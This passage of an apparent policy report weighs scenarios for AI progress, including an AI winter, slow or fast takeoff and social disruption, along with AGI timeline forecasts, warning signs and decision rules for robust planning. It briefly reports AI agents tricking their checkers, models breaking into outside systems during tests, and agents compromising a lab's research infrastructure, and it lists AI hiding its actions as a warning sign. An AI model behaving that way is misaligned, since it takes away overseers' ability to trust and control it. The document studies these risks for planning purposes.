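Sarma and colleagues list five things that could cause another AI winter: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. They don't develop it as a scenario, but they think that in a sustained slump the timing of AGI would matter less than innovation policy and competition between countries. For planning, the possible causes can be reduced to four, which differ in how long a delay might last and how suddenly it could end.

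### Methods stop improving

Developers have improved models largely by training them on more data with more computing power, and the data may run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the good public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train a model on tasks that software can check, such as whether a program runs. But each kind of work needs its own checker, and a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models will fall short of human intelligence at any size, because they have no model of the world and can't plan.

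AI progress showed little sign of a plateau in 2026. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open problem in mathematics) by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. But software can check a proof, so AI could keep improving at mathematics and still stall at negotiation or strategy, where results are harder to check. Such a plateau would last until somebody found a better method, which might take anywhere from one year to thirty.

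### Investment collapses

Investors pay for data centres before anyone knows whether customers will cover the cost, and they may stop if revenue disappoints. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how the spread of a technology through a network can lead to chaotic cycles of boom and bust. Such a model makes a crash plausible but can't predict when it would happen.

Far more money is at stake than in earlier booms. The most ambitious AI project of the 1980s received roughly $500 million over a decade, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by 2025. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may spend this much because they fear falling behind, so the spending doesn't prove that AGI is near. The Information reports that Anthropic raised its 2026 revenue forecast by 20 percent but pushed back the date by which it expects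 to take in more cash than it spends. Demand is growing, but the company still depends on outside money.

A crash would leave existing chips and models in place, probably at lower prices. It would do more damage to work that brings in no revenue, such as safety research.

### Governments or courts impose limits

A law, a court order or a treaty like Plan A could stop companies from training more powerful models even if they had the money and the methods. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Even if the non-profits won, the court couldn't stop developers in China.

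Congress had passed none of the three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Legal limits can end suddenly if a higher court overturns an order or a treaty collapses. By then, companies might have accumulated more chips and better ideas, so progress could be faster than before the limits, as Davidson fears would happen with Plan A. Planners would therefore have to prepare for the end of the limits as soon as the limits took effect.

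### Supply fails

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could hold up AI development for years. In the Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario, a conflict disrupts supply chains and progress slows after 2028. The office adds that a lack of electricity or computing power could restrict the use of AI in many other futures.

Governments can also deliberately cut the supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, one of these developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it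 loses this access entirely. The rule could slow Chinese AI considerably, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips available to the American companies in the lead.

In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses a different kind of shortage, caused by demand for computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this demand to make computing power at least ten times as expensive in the coming years, which would price out trivial uses such as short AI-generated videos. AI companies could still outbid other users for the chips they needed for research, so the shortage might delay everyday AI more than AGI. A war would probably delay both and could cut people off from AI they already relied on.

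### Slow Burn and the Plateau

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power is short, current model designs reach their limits, and developers can't get enough good data on specialised work. The AI market also falls in 2028. Credit tightens and many start-ups fail, but the large technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered, and developers concentrate on products and industrial capacity.

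Even if AGI is delayed, in this scenario AI writes nearly all code in 2030, outperforms experts in cybersecurity and handles well-defined errands about as well as a competent assistant. Many office workers manage several AI agents throughout the day. People are still better at open-ended work, such as setting goals and building relationships. The officials also expect AI to be poor at producing new insights, but three months after they published the scenario, that expectation already looked doubtful for mathematics. Economic growth barely rises, mainly because companies and the public restrict what AI may do.

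The officials warn that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised later. Developers in the scenario keep looking for new model designs, and a design that depends less on computing power could restart rapid progress after governments have stopped paying attention.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in its Plateau scenario, written for the Centre for Future Generations. Good data runs short, agents learn to trick their checkers, and a trade war and a weak economy scare off investors. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one last training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used.

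The scenario has two endings, depending on the result of the run. In "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and start-ups close. People keep using small, cheap models on their phones, and investors cautiously return in 2028. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds, and policymakers treat it as an isolated success. Four months later, a competitor has a similar model and lets anyone download it. Researchers break its safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use uncensored versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments.

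The first part of the story is out of date because it has progress flattening by late 2026. The two endings are still useful because they start from the same conditions in early 2027, yet one leads to a calm recovery and the other to a crisis within a year. A government that disbanded its AI team during the plateau would have only months to rebuild it.

### Fast progress with slow effects

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even if AGI arrives early, its effects could take decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which eventually changed almost everything.

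Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and society gradually adapts. The last stage can require new laws, new habits and differently organised companies. Each stage can only move so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. AI that improved its own design wouldn't remove obstacles like this, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to transform the economy quickly.

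The evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view is how people use AI, not how impressive or disappointing a new model is. People often cite ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as proof of rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early users, and that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day.

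Growth then picked up again, and there were around 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Anthropic (2025), which has an interest in the matter, reports that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. It also reports that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. These figures count users, though, so someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as much as someone who hands over half their job.

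### How the argument fared in 2026

The American economy has so far behaved roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) is otherwise critical of them, agreed in May that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and even some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI were growing.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because good human teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026, AFP reports. In a separate comparison that summer, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems were statistically tied, according to Ben Wilson of Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per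 question, down from 20 in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but it will fail if AI systems keep improving at close to that rate.

Other events count more clearly against their view. They argue that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the Claude models that broke into real outside systems did so during tests. They also wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself, and conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it ever did. AI agents are still well short of automating research, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23 percent in March.

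*Lab vs. Life* questions another step in the argument, the claim that each round of AI progress must wait until the last one is widely used. It raises the possibility that a superhuman coder would develop general skills and need little feedback to advance in other fields. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

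### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Slow adoption alone can't justify this investment, because a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adapt. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Thompson, therefore makes a separate argument about attack and defence.

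Governments can restrict nuclear weapons, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which few people can get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Restrictions might give defenders those months, but to keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, governments would have to control open models, then paid access, and perhaps research itself. A cheaper training method could still make these controls ineffective.

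Better defences help wherever an attack comes from. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found software flaws on a scale no person can match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

The argument is strongest for software, which defenders can often repair within days. It is weaker for a new disease, since one successful attack could kill many people before a vaccine was ready. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI isn't particularly hard to keep under control, and resilience would look less adequate if they were wrong. They admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and that the US government is bad at the coordination this policy requires.

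### What an early bet costs, and what a delay rewards

People who are sure that AGI is about to arrive may abandon a career or spend savings that they later turn out to need. Governments can make similar mistakes. If a health ministry cut medical school places because it expected AI to replace doctors, and AI progress then stalled, the country could be short of doctors for a decade.

Officials who predict AGI by a certain date also lose credibility if it doesn't arrive by then. They may struggle to get money or attention for their next warning, which would be especially dangerous if a breakthrough followed a quiet period.

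The harm done by premature rules is harder to see. Sarma and colleagues mention paperwork that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, limits on open models, which can concentrate power by restricting access, and research that never starts. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now rely on encryption.

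Some early spending keeps its value. A government that hires people to test AI models will still need them if AGI is twenty years away, because existing models can already do harm. Alignment research would have time to produce results, as in a slow takeoff, but it would need public funding that continued when AI shares fell.

Countries would gain more from using AI well than from inventing it. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their whole economy, regardless of who invented it. China has this advantage in Slow Burn because of its factories and its experience of deploying AI at scale. Other governments could help hospitals and small firms use existing models. They could also keep a small team following AI research, which would cost little by comparison and could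 warn them if the delay was about to end.

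## How likely is each scenario, and what signs would show which one is unfolding?

Nobody has a reliable probability for any of the four scenarios, and the people who write such scenarios often decline to estimate one. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its 2026 scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about the decisions that could lead to each future.

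### The dispute over probabilities

There is a technical reason not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. The probabilities would have to add up to 100 percent, which works only if exactly one scenario can happen, and the British officials expect the real future to mix elements of several or move from one into another. Estimating how likely Slow Burn is would first require agreeing on how closely events must match it to count.

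Publishing a probability can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A government that announced a 70 percent chance of a fast takeoff might encourage companies to race, but it could avoid this by keeping the estimate private.

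A planner with a limited budget has to weigh the scenarios. A ministry that spends nine-tenths of its AI money on retraining and the rest on testing dangerous models has judged which futures matter, even if nobody wrote that judgement down. Splitting the money equally is a judgement too. Budgets also reflect costs and how bad each future would be, so nobody can work out the ministry's probabilities from its spending. Writing the probabilities down at least lets colleagues object to them.

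Slow aligned takeoff, fast uncertain takeoff, social disruption and delayed AGI don't overlap, because they come from the answers to four yes-or-no questions. A planner can therefore estimate the chance of each answer separately and multiply. Suppose a planner thinks that if AGI arrives, slow and fast takeoffs are equally likely. In a slow takeoff, people have a 70 percent chance of keeping control, and if they do, institutions have a 50 percent chance of absorbing the effects. If AGI doesn't arrive, institutions have a 75 percent chance of absorbing the effects. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the results depend on the chance that AGI arrives within the planning period.

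| Outcome | If AGI has a 40 percent chance | If AGI has an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow aligned takeoff | 7 percent | 14 percent |
| Fast uncertain takeoff | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Social disruption | 22 percent | 19 percent |
| Delayed AGI | 45 percent | 15 percent |
| Slow takeoff in which people lose control | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Doubling the chance of AGI cuts the probability of delayed AGI to a third but barely changes the probability of social disruption, which can happen with or without AGI. On these assumptions, officials who disagree about timelines should still agree on roughly how much attention to give to jobs and public trust.

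### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts concern only when AGI, or something like it, will arrive. The dates have moved much closer. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this estimate no longer seems plausible, and that the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail.

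The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. By late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier again, and they changed little in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

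| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (survey) | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50 percent chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers (same survey) | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50 percent chance by 2116 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Median of mid-2028 |
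| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

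The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

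One study of one company is limited evidence for this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. If AI caused the same 80 percent of that smaller acceleration, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the result.

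Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic. Most of these methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the fully automated researcher. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but several methods depend on evidence from Anthropic or on employees' reports of their own productivity, so the same mistake could affect more than one of them. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

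All of its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner who sees a one-in-five chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent expert-beating AI before 2028 should therefore lower the 35–65 percent range to 28–52 percent.

### Whose forecasts to believe

Past accuracy is of limited help in choosing between forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well at predicting that year's progress as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for AGI.

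Experts have also been too cautious. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and professional-level forecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected much of this error, but the forecasters hadn't.

A detailed scenario can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right, since the first is mostly about what AI can do and the second about how much it speeds up AI research.

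### How wording moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 69 years earlier than the median date for full automation of labour, when they could do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires companies to deploy AI as well as develop it. But Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the two dates should have been much closer together.

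The most likely explanation is that the questions bring different things to mind. Someone asked about tasks may think of translating a letter or writing code, while someone asked about occupations may think of surgeons and plumbers and try to imagine the last one losing their job. The format of the question also affects the answers. Some respondents named the year by which an event had a 50 percent chance of happening, while others gave its chance of happening by a particular year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

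Changes in forecasts over time are more informative if the question stays the same. Grace used the same wording in 2016 and 2022, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, but only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before, so the answers could have changed partly because different people gave them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that reduces this problem by surveying its members repeatedly. In its eighth round, published in June, the panel repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time.

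For planning, the direction of these shifts is more useful than any of the dates. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous round, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Prediction markets and models based on computing power also now give earlier dates. These methods share some weaknesses, but they are unlikely to have all shifted the same way by chance.

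### Tying forecasts to scenarios

In their 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay *A Better Crystal Ball*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies what makes forecasters accurate, proposed a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write scenarios, then derive from each one a set of short-term questions that forecasters can answer. As the questions are resolved, planners see which scenario the world is moving towards and learn which forecasters to trust. Sarma and colleagues similarly want regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

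A sign is useful if its probability differs between scenarios. Suppose a planner in early 2026 thought a fast takeoff and a long delay equally likely. The planner saw a 60 percent chance that AI would be speeding up research at least 1.5-fold by the end of the year if a fast takeoff was coming, and a 10 percent chance if AGI was going to be delayed. If the speed-up occurs, the planner should think a fast takeoff six times as likely as a delay. But if the planner also saw a 50 percent chance of the speed-up before a slow takeoff, it hardly helps to distinguish slow from fast.

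The Centre for Future Generations has already written some definitions that would make good forecasting questions. It defines job loss, for example, as AI raising American unemployment at least five percentage points above what it would otherwise have been. A "discontinuous take-off" means that a leading developer goes from automating half its research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre left both out of its nine core parameters. The unemployment question would need an agreed way to decide which job losses AI had caused.

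### Measuring the automation of AI research

Automation of AI research deserves the closest attention because it starts the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the most detailed recent account from a company, reports a 46 percent success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

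These success rates cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't show how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI. If researchers delegated only a tenth of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46 percent success rate would mean that AI completed less than 5 percent of all such tasks alone. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

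Performance is uneven too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

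Anthropic measures something closer to AI's share of the work. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take people. One weakness of the estimate is that Claude produces some of the ratings.

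Workers' own estimates are less reliable but cover a longer period. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. They thought their speed had tripled, which suggests that much of the extra output had little value.

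These measures differ too much for a trigger such as "AI automates half of AI research" to work without further definition. OpenAI's 46 percent seems close to that threshold and Anthropic's 26 percent about halfway to it, though the two companies could be equally automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much research AI does, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. If several companies used the same definitions and let outsiders check the figures, officials could compare them.

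### Task length, control failures, jobs and investment

The length of tasks that AI can complete has been the most popular measure of progress, but it is becoming harder to use. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's longest measurement, 12 hours, was already close to the limit of its tests because long tasks are expensive to create and check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their lengths are based on how long they take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee might be much faster. No one knows what task length would show that AI could replace programmers, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also began using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds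 up their programmers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of models that reason before they answer.

Failures to control AI matter most when they affect AI research itself. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some of the training later resumed. A failure that developers find and repair can still happen in a slow aligned takeoff. Repeated failures of the same kind, or attempts by an AI to hide what it did, would be much worse signs.

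Sarma and colleagues published a list of indicators that described how things stood in early 2026. Much of it is now out of date.

| Indicator | Early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Well below experts on the most novel tests | AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Automation of AI research | AI boosts productivity, but people direct the research | Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks is about 1.9 times as fast as before; people still set research priorities |
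| Economic value | No visible effect on the economy as a whole | American growth was still average in May |
| Investment | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Four companies plan to spend more than $700 billion this year, mostly on infrastructure |
| Security-related abilities | Limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Agents have broken into real computer systems during tests |

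The investment total is a rough estimate from the AI Prophecy Index, an AI-assisted website that adds up the investment plans of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. It covers far more than single training runs, so the two figures in that row don't measure growth.

The next table shows what each kind of evidence would suggest about the four scenarios.

| Signpost | Slow aligned takeoff | Fast uncertain takeoff | Social disruption | Delayed AGI |
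|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | Rises over several years, with a modest effect on the pace | Rises within months, and each increase speeds up the next | Could be high or low | Levels off, or rises without speeding up progress |
| Length of tasks completed | Grows steadily in many kinds of work | Grows faster and faster, at first mainly in software and research | Grows in ordinary office work while AI gets cheaper | Stops growing, or grows only where software can check the result |
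| Control failures | Developers explain them, and they become rarer | AI interferes with research or hides its actions, and companies carry on | Most harm comes from people misusing AI | Failures continue but involve less capable systems |
| Employment | Jobs change, but total employment holds up | Changes too late to give warning | Unemployment rises and displaced workers struggle to find new jobs | Losses stay within a few occupations |
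| Investment and chips | Spending grows, but shortages slow progress | Companies move computing power from customers to research | Companies spend heavily on AI that replaces staff | Spending collapses, or war or export controls cut off chips |

The evidence from late 2026 counts most clearly against a delay caused by a technical plateau. It is much weaker evidence against a delay caused by a war, a crash or a new law, since any of these could follow a period of rapid progress. It doesn't yet distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one, because both would begin with AI doing more of the research. A slow takeoff will look more likely if AI is still speeding up research about 1.7-fold in late 2027, and a fast one will if the speed-up has reached 4-fold.

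Employment evidence is weaker. The payroll records showed that employment has weakened for young people in the most exposed occupations, but this could be an early sign of social disruption or a loss that stays within those occupations. Economists could learn more by tracking whether these workers find other jobs and what those jobs pay.

### Warning time and lead time

A trigger helps only if it leaves officials enough time to get the measurement, make a decision and carry out the response. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, for example, and a parliament might need much longer to act on it.

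Suppose a government wants trained inspectors inside AI companies before AI can complete software projects that would take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. Passing the law and hiring the inspectors will take 12 months. Test results take two months to reach officials, who need another two to decide. The test result that triggers the decision must therefore come at least 16 months before AI can complete 160-hour projects.

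If task length doubles every four months, it will double four times in those 16 months. The trigger must therefore be no higher than:

160 hours / 2^(16/4) = 10 hours

The leading models had passed this trigger by February 2026. If task length doubles every three months, as it did over the previous two years, the trigger should have been about 4 hours. A government that adopted either trigger now would have to start work at once.

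The government could also shorten its response by passing the law and training a small team in advance. The rest of the hiring might then take four months, and the whole process eight months. With task length doubling every four months, the trigger could be 40 hours. But METR's tests were already near their limit at 12 hours, so the government would need a better test or a different signpost. It should also set the trigger somewhat lower than the formula gives, because progress may accelerate.

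Lower triggers cause more false alarms. More false alarms are acceptable for a minor response, such as asking companies for more data, but much less so for a ban that would be hard to reverse.

Rising unemployment, the usual sign of social disruption, appears too late for governments to prepare. It shows up in statistics only after people have lost their jobs, and Sarma and colleagues estimate that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work. Governments therefore have to build the programmes before the job losses begin, even if they spend most of the money later.

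### Thresholds that changed nothing

Sarma and colleagues prefer to use indicators to structure regular reassessments, rather than as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams, mastered tests that researchers had designed to last for years, and gained users very quickly, but none of these changed policy dramatically. Officials can rarely specify the right threshold in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses one.

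Their examples show that a milestone alone is unlikely to prompt a government to act. They are weaker evidence against triggers planned in advance, since nobody had promised to act when an AI passed a law exam. Even a promise might not be enough. The Centre for Future Generations considered a future in which a leading company crosses one of its own safety thresholds without the required protections, which should in theory force it to pause. The Centre was very unsure whether the company would stop or find a way to continue.

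## How can one find preparations that hold up across scenarios?

Many preparations have to start before anyone knows which scenario is under way, so planners need robust ones, which do acceptably well in every scenario even if they are best in none. A contingent preparation is worth making in only one scenario, so planners should tie it to a trigger. Identifying robust preparations requires a rule for comparing results across scenarios, and sensible rules sometimes lead to different choices.

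### Four decision rules

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans. It can carry on as usual, bet on a fast takeoff by moving most of its AI money and staff into emergency preparations, or hedge by preparing a little for every scenario. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Plan | Slow aligned takeoff | Fast uncertain takeoff | Social disruption | Delayed AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
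| Carry on as usual | 80 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Bet on fast | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Hedge | 70 | 35 | 60 | 75 |

The textbook rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its scores weighted by each scenario's probability. If all four scenarios are equally likely, carrying on averages 50, the bet 35 and the hedge 60, so the hedge is the best choice by this rule.

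The government can also work out how much the probabilities matter. Suppose a fast takeoff has probability p and the other three scenarios are equally likely. In those three, the bet averages 30 and the hedge about 68.3. The bet is therefore better than the hedge only if:

50p + 30(1 − p) > 35p + 68.3(1 − p)

This is true only when p, the chance of a fast takeoff, is above about 72 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 20 and 60 percent could still agree on the hedge, because both estimates are below that threshold.

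Another rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst scores are 10 for carrying on, 20 for the bet and 35 for the hedge, so the hedge wins again. This rule needs no probabilities, but it depends only on each plan's worst result. A plan that scored 36 in every scenario would beat the hedge, although it would do far worse in three of the four.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in which planners take a weighted average of each plan's best and worst scores, giving the best score more weight if they are optimistic (TU Delft, *Lecture Slides Chapter 10*, 2010). In this example, carrying on beats the hedge when the best score gets more than 62.5 percent of the weight.

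The statistician L. J. Savage proposed a rule based on regret, the difference between a plan's score in a scenario and the best score any available plan achieves there. In a fast takeoff, for example, the best score is 50 and the hedge scores 35, so the hedge's regret is 15. The planner finds each plan's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the plan with the smallest one.

| Plan | Slow aligned takeoff | Fast uncertain takeoff | Social disruption | Delayed AGI | Largest regret |
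|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Bet on fast | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Hedge | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The hedge is easily the best plan by this rule. The TU Delft slides recommend the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. A minister who hedged could tell an inquiry that no other plan would have done more than 15 points better, whatever happened.

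Planners can also look for a plan that is good enough in every scenario. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision*, call this "robust satisficing". The planner first decides what result is acceptable, then chooses the plan that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. If the government needs at least 30 points, only the hedge is good enough in all four scenarios. If it needs 40, no plan meets that standard in all four, so the government has to lower the standard or find a better plan.

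### How small changes alter the choice

The hedge ranks first under all four rules, but this depends on its score in a fast takeoff, the least certain number in the table. If its safeguards take a year to set up and the takeoff lasts six months, the hedge might score 5 instead of 35.

| Rule | If the hedge scores 35 in a fast takeoff | If it scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, equal weights | Hedge | Hedge |
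| Best worst case | Hedge | Bet on fast |
| Smallest maximum regret | Hedge | Carry on as usual |
| At least 30 in every scenario | Hedge | None |

The hedge's largest regret is now 45, so carrying on, whose largest regret is 40, wins under the regret rule. This is strange, because carrying on scores only 10 in the scenario that gave the hedge its regret of 45.

Now suppose the government's lawyers rule out the bet on a fast takeoff. The best available score in a fast takeoff falls from 50 to 10, which cuts the hedge's regret there from 45 to 5. The hedge's largest regret is now 15, in a delay, while the largest regret from carrying on is still 40, so the hedge is again the choice under the regret rule. Removing the bet has changed the choice between the other two plans, even though the bet was not the best plan under either the regret rule or equal weights.

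The University of Washington's *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a set of student exercises, uses examples like this to show that the regret rule breaks Chernoff's condition. Under that condition, someone who would choose tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice should still choose tea if the café runs out of juice. One defence of the regret rule is that regret is about missed opportunities, and nobody can blame a minister for failing to choose an illegal plan. But this defence doesn't help much if officials can influence which plans go on the list, because an official who wanted to carry on as usual could keep the bet on the list just to make the hedge look bad.

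Savage recognised other problems with the rule, which Lempert and colleagues list in their 2003 study. In a group, one person's view can count as much as a view that everyone else shares, and people can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take a scenario. The rule can also give too much weight to very unlikely disasters.

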